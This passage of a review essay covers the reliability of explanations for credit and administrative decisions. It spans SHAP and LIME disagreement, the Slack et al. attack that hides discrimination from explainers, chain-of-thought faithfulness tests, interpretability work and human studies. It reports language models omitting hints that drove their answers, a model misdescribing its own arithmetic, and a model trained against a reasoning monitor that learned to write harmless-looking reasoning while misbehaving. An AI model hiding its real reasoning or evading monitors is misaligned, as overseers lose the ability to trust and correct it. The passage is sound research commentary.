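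The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets covering criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One measure was the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. Stricter measures also required the inputs to have the same rank, or to push the prediction in the same direction. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods shared more of their top five inputs, but any two lists of five out of seven must have at least three in common. On news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90, when both treated patches of the image as inputs.

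In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. In the two-fault example, correct calculations give −45, −66 and −80 for the same late payment. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more. This would reduce some confusion for engineers, but two methods that agree can still both omit what the applicant needs to know.

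More recent work shows that the same method can give different explanations for the same decision. Calculating exact Shapley values for d inputs takes 2ᵈ⁻¹ comparisons per input, which is 2 in the example and far more than any computer could do for a model with four hundred inputs. In practice, programs use a random sample of combinations and reference files. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same models and files, with 100 reference files each time. In one German Credit case, the model confidently refused the applicant both times, but the first run attributed the refusal to the amount of the loan, its duration and her existing credit lines, and the second attributed it to her savings, her current account and her credit history.

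More advanced sampling did not remove this instability. Grouping the reference files into clusters made the results steadier, but they could then differ sharply from the results for the full set. Computing time is a weak excuse for unstable results when a bank has to explain only one refusal. Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 cases in about 24 hours on one graphics chip, or roughly ten seconds each. At that speed, the bank could run the method many times and average the results, though it would still have to choose the reference files.

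With a readable model, an estimated explanation can be compared with the right answer. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applies SHAP and LIME to a model whose exact overall input importances are known. It scores each method's ranking of the inputs against the true ranking, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. SHAP rose from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed near 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and only about six of its ten strongest inputs were in the true top ten. These figures concern importance across all patients, so errors for a single patient could be larger or smaller.

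Explanations also depend on the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that tree-based and linear models give systematically different attributions even when their predictions are identical. *Signal or noise?*, a study of heart recordings, retrained the same network from different random starting points and found a correlation of only 0.52 between the resulting explanations. An explanation can be faithful to one of these models without being faithful to the others, so a loan applicant who follows its advice may find that the advice no longer works after the bank retrains its model. When Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical person in the German Credit data, fewer than half of those that worked for one type of model also worked for another.

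### Hiding discrimination from the explanation

LIME and SHAP both test a model on invented files, many of which look nothing like real ones. One might combine a two-year credit history with a mortgage taken out thirty years ago. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest company could exploit this. They built a model with a detector that predicts whether a file is real or invented. The model applies a discriminatory rule to real files and a harmless rule to invented ones, so the explanation describes the harmless rule.

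They tested this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The discriminatory rule used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. The trick made LIME attribute the decision to a harmless input in every test case for the defendants and communities, and in 91% of cases for the loan applicants. The trick was less effective against SHAP. With one harmless input as a decoy, it worked in 84% of cases for the defendants, 100% for the communities and 85% for the loan applicants. With two decoys, it worked in only 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities.

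The disguised model that fooled SHAP matched the original discriminatory decisions for only 91% of defendants, 80% of loan applicants and 75% of communities, because the detector sometimes misclassified real files as invented. The version that fooled LIME matched all of the original decisions.

The experiment assumes that a regulator can query the model and run the explanation method but can't read the code. If she could read the code, she could find the detector. She could also take real files, change only the applicant's race and compare the decisions, which would probably expose the bias because the altered files would still look real. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. But a bank that writes its own explanations doesn't need this trick, because it can choose an explanation that is both true and flattering.

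### What an attribution cannot reveal

The two lenders who both sent −45 and −55 illustrate a more general problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, prove that for many models these numbers cannot reliably tell a user how the model would respond to a change. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

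- **Completeness:** the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for the reference files.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input's number depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference file to the person's file.

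The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the person's value and that some reference files lie outside the range the user is asking about. The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear shapes outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

Suppose the user wants to know whether a longer credit history would raise or lower the score. Sensitivity is how often her test detects a fall when there is one, and specificity is how often it correctly reports a rise. Under these assumptions, any test based only on the attribution satisfies

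specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for the least favourable models in the family. If the test detects 80% of falls, it may report a rise correctly only 20% of the time. She could do equally well by ignoring the model and answering "fall" at random 80% of the time.

The proof changes the model's output for inputs the user isn't examining. For example, two models might score people only on the length of their credit history. Both give 600 points at 24 months and average 650 across the reference files, so both attribute −50 points to a 24-month history. In the first model, the score rises in the 25th month, while in the second it falls that month and rises steeply later. The attribution is the same, even though a person with a 24-month history would need opposite advice about waiting another month.

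The theorem doesn't apply to the two-fault lender, whose inputs are only yes or no, or to linear models, where these methods recover the right answer. It is also a worst-case result, so the methods might do better on real models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and took 20 examples from each dataset. They varied one input at a time to see how the model responded, then checked whether the attributions had predicted the response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simpler methods based on the model's slope sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

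They recommend defining the question and then querying the model directly. For a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs, they calculate that roughly 20,000 queries are enough to test whether changing ten inputs by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. The test produces no false positives and detects over 90% of real effects. For a single input, their formula gives a 92% detection rate after five queries, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

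Later theory extends the problem to other methods and clarifies the exceptions. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what an explanation teaches someone who already knows the model's output. They compare the set of models that could have given that output with the subset that would also have given the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the subset is less complex, where complexity is how well the models in a set can fit random noise.

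By this standard, she learns nothing from SHAP if the model is an unrestricted decision tree, or from a counterfactual if it is an arbitrary smooth function. Suppose a bank says that she would get the loan with €4,000 less debt. If the model can be any smooth function, she might be refused again with €5,000 less. The counterfactual is informative if the bank also guarantees a limit on how quickly the score can change, and SHAP is informative for trees with only a few levels. A developer could also show that an explanation holds for a whole region around the applicant's file. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods would satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act without such additions.

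When inputs carry overlapping information, as income and rent do, two equally accurate models may rank their importance in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no full ranking can then be faithful to both models and also stay the same when a bank switches between them. This matters most to a bank that keeps retraining its model, and less to an applicant asking about the version used to refuse her.

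### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial situations. An engineer looking for a fault in her own model wants the most revealing explanation, and can try several methods until one helps. A bank that has refused an applicant has a reason to give whichever explanation is hardest to challenge. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can do this without lying, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. The bank can choose the method, its settings, the reference files and the model itself.

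They also found that explanations may be of little help in judging whether a model is any good. They trained one model to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another on randomly assigned diagnoses. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart.

They argue that an examiner who can query the model to check an explanation should ignore the explanation and test the model's decisions herself. This is good advice for a regulator with data and staff, but it doesn't help an applicant, who gets one letter and can't query the model.

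A regulator could also limit the bank's freedom by prescribing the method, settings and reference files in advance. Accounting rules similarly make companies' figures comparable, even where another convention would have been equally reasonable. Bordt and colleagues are right that no method is uniquely correct, but a prescribed method only has to prevent the bank from choosing after it has seen the results. The bank could still choose a model that looks good under the prescribed method. Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial situation.

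### Asking a narrower question

Defenders of these methods reply that critics expect too much of a single number. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) compare explanations to statistics. An average income doesn't describe everyone, but nobody calls it false, because people know what question an average answers. Bordt and colleagues complain that researchers rarely say what question an explanation method answers.

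*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* makes a similar argument, which Herrera summarises in *Attentiveness on criticisms and definition about Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. It argues that a method isn't wrong just because someone can manipulate it, and that each purpose needs its own method. A counterfactual meant to help someone succeed next time should leave out her age, because she can't change it, but one meant to help her contest the decision should include it, because the decision may have been unlawfully based on her age. Herrera also cites the philosopher John Zerilli, who thinks a simplified explanation is usually enough to assess a decision, even if it isn't fully faithful to the network's calculations.

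This reply answers part of the criticism. "Without the late payment, your score would have been 680" is true whatever else the model does, and the lender can prove it by running the model on the corrected file. Günther and colleagues would call the statement uninformative about an arbitrary model, but the applicant didn't ask about the whole model. Shapley values are equally exact when the question is how to divide 100 points fairly between two faults. The failures that Bilodeau and colleagues found occur when someone uses the answer to one question to answer a different one.

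A narrow question can also be about either the model or the world, and a method may be right about only one of them. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals for assigning importance to inputs that have no statistical association with the outcome. A model can use such an input to cancel out noise in another input. The input doesn't predict who repays on its own, but an applicant who wants to know what affected her score should be told about it.

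The defence works less well for someone who doesn't know which question to ask. If the applicant knew that her file contained another person's late payment, she would ask whether it affected the decision. But if the lender's letter answers only a question about her credit history, it won't prompt her to check the file.

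## Explaining the decisions of large language models

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches all examine a model from the outside. These methods can seem unnecessary for a language model, because anyone can ask the model to explain its decision and get an answer in clear prose.

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring formula with a language model that reads the whole application. The model returns a refusal and a paragraph of reasons, which mentions the applicant's debts and her four months in her present job. The bank could paste this paragraph into its letter, but the model generated it token by token, as it did the refusal. Even if the applicant's surname made the difference, the model could write about her debts, because people usually cite debts when they refuse a loan.

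Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so this reasoning can affect the answer, which gives it a better claim to be an explanation than reasons written afterwards. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 out of 42.

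### Planting a reason and looking for it

To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers need to know at least one thing that really influenced the answer. They usually arrange this by adding a hint to an exam question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses this procedure:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Give it the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
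3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to D.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = (cases where the hint changed the answer and the reasoning acknowledges it) / (all cases where the hint changed the answer)

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two "reasoning models" trained to write long chains of thought, by adding six types of hint to questions from two standard collections, MMLU and GPQA. Some hints were innocent, such as an expert's opinion or the answer the model had supposedly given before, while others suggested misconduct, such as an answer key obtained without permission.

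According to Barez and colleagues and to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of completeness. Rewarding the models for correct answers raised these rates modestly, but the improvement then levelled off. When the models learned in training to exploit hints for a reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

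The test can only detect that one planted factor is missing, so a chain that mentions the professor could still be wrong about everything else. Exam questions with hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time.

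### Why the measured rates differ so much

Young ran the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Size explained very little of this, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged information from unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, but a hint presented as their own earlier answer only 35.5%.

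These figures look much better than Anthropic's, but the two sets are hard to compare. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 59% in another study cited by Barez and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his criterion for an acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

The choice of criterion can greatly change the result. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. He also tried a procedure that searched for telltale words first and sent only unclear cases to a panel of other language models. On the professor hints, the first method gave a rate of 53.9% and the second gave 97.3% for the same texts, probably because many chains mentioned the professor without treating her opinion as grounds for the answer. Similarly, a refusal letter could list the decisive fact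 among several others without indicating that it was decisive.

Young also compared the models' reasoning with the final answers that users see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap. Young interprets it as systematic suppression, but his experiment doesn't establish that. His prompts told the models to select an answer and didn't ask them to disclose what had influenced them, so a short answer would naturally leave out the hint. Still, a refused applicant normally receives only the final text, so the bank should keep the reasoning with its other records of the decision if its supplier provides it.

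*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) also reports systematic underreporting, based on more than 9,000 test cases. All the studies find that models sometimes leave out a decisive factor, but their estimates of how often vary widely.

### The case against treating reasoning as explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a faithful chain of thought has to meet three conditions. Its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must include everything relevant that influenced the answer. The hint tests show chains of thought that fail the third condition. Barez and colleagues also give an example of unsound steps, in which a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then later uses 13 without correcting the mistake. The answer is right, but anyone who followed the written steps would get a different one.

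The remaining condition fails when the written steps don't affect the answer. In one example, a chain of thought derives the square root of 144 from the fact that 12 × 12 = 144. If researchers delete that step, the model still answers 12. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes in its review of the research that reasoning can also continue long after the model has settled on an answer.

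Barez and colleagues suspect that these failures come partly from how language models are built. A network carries out many calculations in parallel, while a chain of thought has to present them one step at a time. The model might recall the square root of 144 from memory and calculate it at the same time, but a single line of argument would describe at most one of these routes. This also makes the deletion test harder to interpret. If both routes lead to 12, removing one doesn't change the answer, even though the model was using both. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence about internal calculations comes from smaller models.

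They recommend that people stop treating a chain of thought as sufficient evidence of how a model works, and test whether changing a step changes the answer. They don't want people to give up chains of thought, which often improve a model's answers and help people check them.

### Incomplete reasons and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test wrongly classifies incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text about a large calculation has to leave things out. They ran the test on three small models and found, like earlier researchers, that it classified at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful. They then put those chains through other tests. For one model, in at least half of the chains they could examine, the answer changed after they made the model "unlearn" one of the steps. This test is fairly easy to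 pass, since a chain needs only one influential step.

They also had the models answer each question many times. They argue that if a model mentions the hint only sometimes, the omission is probably due to limited space. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the professor was close to 90%. For the other two it stayed below 50%, and with other types of hint, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. A later version of the paper by Zaman and Srivastava adds reasoning models and reaches similar conclusions.

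They are right that a chain can leave out a hint and still describe part of what happened. But the hint matters in these tests, because the researchers only count cases in which it changed the answer. The applicant would be in the same position if her surname had led to the refusal and the letter mentioned only her debts. The debts might have played some part, but she would not know what to contest. It also wouldn't help her that one letter in sixteen might have mentioned her surname, since the bank sends only one.

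The evaluation organisation METR defends chains of thought for a different purpose. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether they contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad, which a model needs for long calculations but not for easy ones. It therefore replaced the simple hints with clues that the models had to work out, such as a puzzle whose solution plus four gave the answer. In 21,272 runs, the models could not use the clue without writing out their reasoning. METR found only three of these runs where the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the working nor mentioned the clue.

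METR also built a detector, a language model that read the reasoning and judged whether the answer came from a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. Even at these rates, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when misconduct is rare. If 100 of a bank's 10,000 decisions relied on a forbidden clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others.

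METR's results are more encouraging for a developer trying to catch a model planning sabotage than for the loan applicant. A complicated plan probably has to appear in the text, but a surname, like the professor's opinion, is easy to take in, so a model can use it without writing about it. The detector still did well with simple clues, but it was tested on difficult mathematics problems, where a missing calculation is suspicious. A loan decision has no such calculation to look for, so a paragraph about debts would seem normal even if the surname had influenced the decision.

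Training can also make the text less useful. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found bad intentions in its reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. A bank that trained its model to produce acceptable refusal letters might run a similar risk.

Outsiders have little information about how current models perform on faithfulness tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of these tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind's safety framework reports do not cover it systematically. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less informative to monitors.

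### Tracing the calculation inside the network

Researchers can also check written reasons against the model's internal calculations. The individual numbers in a network are hard to interpret, because each one helps to represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, more readable model to rewrite those numbers as a combination of patterns called features:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

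Here h is the list of numbers at one point in the network, each d is the fixed pattern of one feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is active. There may be millions of features, but training penalises activity, so only a few are active for any given input. People then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Some features don't match any concept people have a word for.

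In their circuit-tracing work, Anthropic researchers used features like these to draw "attribution graphs". Each active feature is a point on the graph, and an arrow between two points shows how much one feature contributes to the other. The researchers removed the weakest connections and followed the rest from the prompt to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to Austin.

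A graph like this is only a hypothesis, because the readable model is an approximation of the original. To test it, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original network with features for California. The answer changed to Sacramento, which is strong evidence that the model had used the state as an intermediate step.

Researchers have used the same method to show that a model gave a false account of its own arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, it combined several approaches, including a kind of lookup table for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

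Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful accounts covered only a small part of what the model did. Interpreting a graph could take hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. A loan application is much longer, and the bank may have thousands of refusals to explain. If the bank rents its model over the internet, it probably can't see the internal numbers needed to make a graph.

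Successful tests also leave some uncertainty. Swapping Texas for California shows that those features affected the answer, but other parts of the network may also have contributed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing a chain of thought with selected internal signals. A match may cover only part of the calculation, so it is not a complete causal account of the model's reasoning.

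In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for finding concepts a model could put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces this method as the "Jacobian lens", named after the mathematical term for a table of rates of change. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the lens measures how each internal pattern affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This identifies patterns for concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it writes them down. The researchers call these patterns the J-space.

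According to Anthropic, the model can use a concept in the J-space for many tasks. Once "France" is active there, for instance, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still held normal conversations but lost its more advanced abilities. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

An auditor might use the lens to look for concepts that a refusal letter leaves out. If the applicant's nationality were active in the J-space but the letter discussed only her debts, the bank would need to explain the discrepancy. Not finding nationality there would be much weaker evidence that it had no influence on the decision. Anthropic says that the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, including recalling simple facts, so a crude association between a surname and a refusal might bypass it.

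### Whether an official can adopt a machine's reasons

These methods are all meant to establish what produced an output. A public authority that gives reasons for a decision may instead be showing that the decision is justified. When Claude described carrying the one, it was wrong about its own calculation, but the method it described does prove that 36 + 59 = 95, and anyone can check it.

Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, applies a similar idea to administrative law. EU and German law require authorities to give reasons so that people can understand and challenge decisions and courts can review them. Pesch considers a language model that reads a building permit application and drafts a complete decision, such as a refusal because the house would stand too close to the neighbouring property.

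Pesch argues that the authority has not fulfilled its duty if it issues the draft without meaningful human involvement. The draft does not show which factors led to the refusal, even if it reads like legal reasoning. The model might have relied on the applicant's name or street because its training data contained refusals of similar people. Pesch also claims that a model's stated reasons always differ from the real ones. This goes beyond the evidence, since written reasoning sometimes does determine the answer. But her conclusion requires only that the authority can't tell whether they differ.

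Pesch reaches the opposite conclusion if an official thoroughly checks the draft. If the official measures the distance on the plans, reads the relevant rule and decides that the refusal is correct, she adopts the reasons as her own, even if she doesn't change a word. Nobody needs to know how the model produced the draft, because the model only made the decision faster. Other legal scholars, including Melanie Fink and Michèle Finck, hold that an authority using machine learning must be able to explain how the system weighed different factors. Pesch replies that this makes sense for a bare score or recommendation, but that a reader can check every part of a written decision against the facts and the law.

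Her argument is convincing when the rules allow only one result. If the house is too close to the boundary and the law allows no exceptions, the refusal is correct, whatever the model relied on. The argument is less convincing when the official has discretion. Suppose the authority may grant an exception, and the model drafts good reasons for refusing one to an applicant with an Arabic name. The official could agree with every sentence and never learn that the model would have drafted equally good reasons for granting an exception to someone with a German name. Pesch herself suggests running the same case again with only the name changed, which is a better test than checking a single draft.

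Officials also have to check the drafts themselves. Pesch warns that a convincing draft makes it tempting to sign without proper scrutiny, and that it will be hard to tell a decision an official really considered from one the model effectively made. A court could treat a draft that officials routinely approve as an automated decision, much as the Court of Justice treated SCHUFA scores that lenders rely on heavily. An authority that wants to defend its decisions on Pesch's grounds would therefore need evidence that its officials scrutinize the drafts. It could record how often they change a draft or, as Pesch suggests, plant errors in some drafts to see whether anyone notices.

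## How much explanation people can take in and use

Pesch's planted errors test the official reading the draft. An official who misses them may have read every sentence and agreed with it. Psychologists and computer scientists similarly test explanations by giving them to people and measuring what those people can then do. The results are often worse than the designers expected, partly because people can think about only a few things at once.

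### How many variables people can relate to one another

Working memory holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about. In the 1950s, the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items, but later estimates are lower. Medical Xpress' *MU psychologists demonstrate simplicity of working memory* (2008) reports a University of Missouri finding that the average person can keep only three or four things in mind.

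Working out how several facts affect one another is harder than remembering them. Graeme Halford and his colleagues measured this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using statistical interactions. The lender that looked for only two faults had a two-way interaction, because a late payment took 10 points off one file and 80 off another. In a three-way interaction, the size of that combined effect would also depend on a third fact, such as whether the applicant rents her home.

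Halford and his colleagues tested 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland (2005). The participants saw bar graphs of interactions between variables beside incomplete descriptions, which they had to complete to match the graphs. They had to consider all the variables together, so they could not easily split a problem into smaller ones. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction they did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most people can consider together.

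The four-input limit applies to inputs that interact, so people can still follow some models with more than four inputs. A clerk can add up a scorecard with twelve attributes because she needs only one attribute and a running total at any moment. This distinction makes the limit more useful than the three-dimensional one that Holzinger's group suggested. People can also get around the limit by treating several variables as one. A loan officer might combine income, rent and debts into what the applicant has left each month and then consider three other facts alongside it, though she would no longer see the effect of rent by itself.

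A letter from the bank could therefore name a dozen factors and still be usable if each one had a fixed effect. If five factors interacted, most readers could not work out the result from the list.

### Testing readers

Researchers mainly use three tests of whether someone understands a model. They ask the person to predict its output for a new case, to notice when its output is wrong, or to say how the output would change if an input changed. A person can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, an applicant who knows the Shapley values of her two faults can account for her whole score, but if she used those values to work out what she would have scored without one of the faults, she would probably get it wrong.

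In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared five ways of explaining models of text and tabular data by asking people to predict the models' outputs and answer what-if questions. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a model's output on tabular data, and a method based on typical examples helped them answer what-if questions. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

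### A simple formula and a flat with three bathrooms

Many computer scientists assume that people will use a model better if it is simple and they can see inside it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and published their hypotheses in advance.

The participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some had a model that used only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had a model that used all eight. Some could see the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the prediction. The models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference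 in how people treated them came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The group that could see a two-fact formula guessed the predictions best. It also reported slightly more confidence in the model than the group with a hidden eight-fact formula, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not follow the model any more closely. On average, people would have priced ordinary apartments more accurately if they had copied the model's predictions.

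The last two apartments were included to test whether people would notice a bad prediction. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $350,000 for every extra bathroom no matter how few bedrooms there were. People who had a model gave higher estimates than a comparison group without one. Those who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who could not, even though they had the information they needed to spot the error. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, produced the same result.

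The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. They also thought that people who had just guessed a high prediction might stick to it. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and this time the people with the formula did no worse on the traps. This experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

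weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A value of 1 means that someone adopted the prediction, and 0.5 means that she moved halfway from her own estimate to the prediction. The average was about the same for the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. Describing the hidden model as a human expert also made no significant difference.

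In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants received a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people depart from the bad prediction, and among those who received it, seeing the formula no longer did significant harm.

The participants were laypeople who were paid a flat fee and lost nothing if they estimated badly. A loan officer who has used the same scorecard for years would find it less distracting. Still, an officer concentrating on the scorecard's points could well overlook something odd in the file, such as a 22-year-old with a thirty-year credit history.

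The experiments also provide some evidence in favour of readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the traps by reading the formula and noticing how much weight it gave to bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a hidden model. An auditor with a week to study the bank's formula could find its weak points in the same way, even if the formula doesn't help an officer with thirty files to get through before lunch.

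### Learning from a machine's rules

Another test of an explanation is whether it makes people better at the task. The British AI pioneer Donald Michie included this test in his 1988 definition of machine learning. A system meets his weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in symbols. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach what it has learned to people, who must then perform better than they would after studying the data on their own. The bank's opaque model meets only the weak criterion. A scorecard learned from data would meet the strong criterion, but it would not meet the ultra-strong one until someone had measured an improvement in the loan officers' performance.

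Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London and his colleagues carried out such a test in 2018 with Metagol, a program that learns short logical rules from examples. Participants could not work out a certain concept from the examples, but they could apply the definition Metagol produced. In another experiment, people found a program harder to understand if it was complex or if it relied on intermediate concepts without meaningful names. Learned features in neural networks often lack meaningful names too.

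In 2021, Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues showed that such rules can also do harm. People learned a simple two-player game, either by themselves or with rules that a machine had learned. The researchers proposed that a rule helps only if a person can learn it and apply it with less mental effort than the method they would otherwise use, a range they called the "cognitive window". People given rules inside this window played significantly better than people who had taught themselves, but those given rules outside it played significantly worse, even though the rules were correct.

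The exact limits depend on the task, so those found for a board game can't be applied to credit scoring. But the second limit suggests why a loan officer might ignore an accurate explanation. If she needs ten minutes to trace a score and two to judge the file herself, she has little reason to trace the score, and she may make mistakes if she tries.

### Asking people whether they understood

Performance tests take time, and physicians are expensive participants, so researchers often ask people to rate explanations instead. Holzinger and colleagues measure an explanation's quality by its causability, the extent to which it gives a human expert "a specified level of causal understanding with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a particular context of use. They took the idea from usability, which software designers measure in similar terms. They describe explainability as a property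 of a system and causability as a property of a person. The same highlighted image of a tissue sample could therefore have high causability for a pathologist and almost none for her patient.

They also point out that to measure causal understanding, a researcher needs a causal model to compare it with, and most machine learning systems do not contain one. Somebody first has to work out how the system's statistical patterns correspond to causes that a physician would recognise.

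The 2019 paper called for a scale, and Andreas Holzinger, André Carrington and Heimo Müller published one, the System Causability Scale, the following year. An expert rates her agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5, for example that she understood the explanation in the context of her work, or that she needed no support to understand it. The total is divided by 50 to give a score between 0.2 and 1. The scale is quick to use and can alert developers to explanations that arrive too late or lack detail, but it records only the expert's opinion. She may give high marks to a plausible but false explanation because she does not know that it misled her. Effectiveness, which is part of the definition of causability, would have to be tested separately.

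People also overestimate their own understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips. Participants lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the devices worked, an effect Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues found the same effect with SHAP explanations, in a supervised study of 40 people and an online study of 107. The participants, who had no technical training, became less sure that they understood the model after the researchers questioned them about it.

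An explanation may not need content to be convincing. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a program that recommended meals. Some users received a real explanation, some received a sentence that conveyed no information, and the rest received no explanation. Trust was similar after the real and the empty explanations, but the study had only 30 participants, so the result is only suggestive.

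A Dutch survey suggests that the illusion also exists outside the laboratory. PPC Land reports that 57% of 1,480 residents said they knew that algorithms processed their personal data and understood how. The survey company then held discussions with 21 residents and found that even those who believed they understood had only a general picture.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

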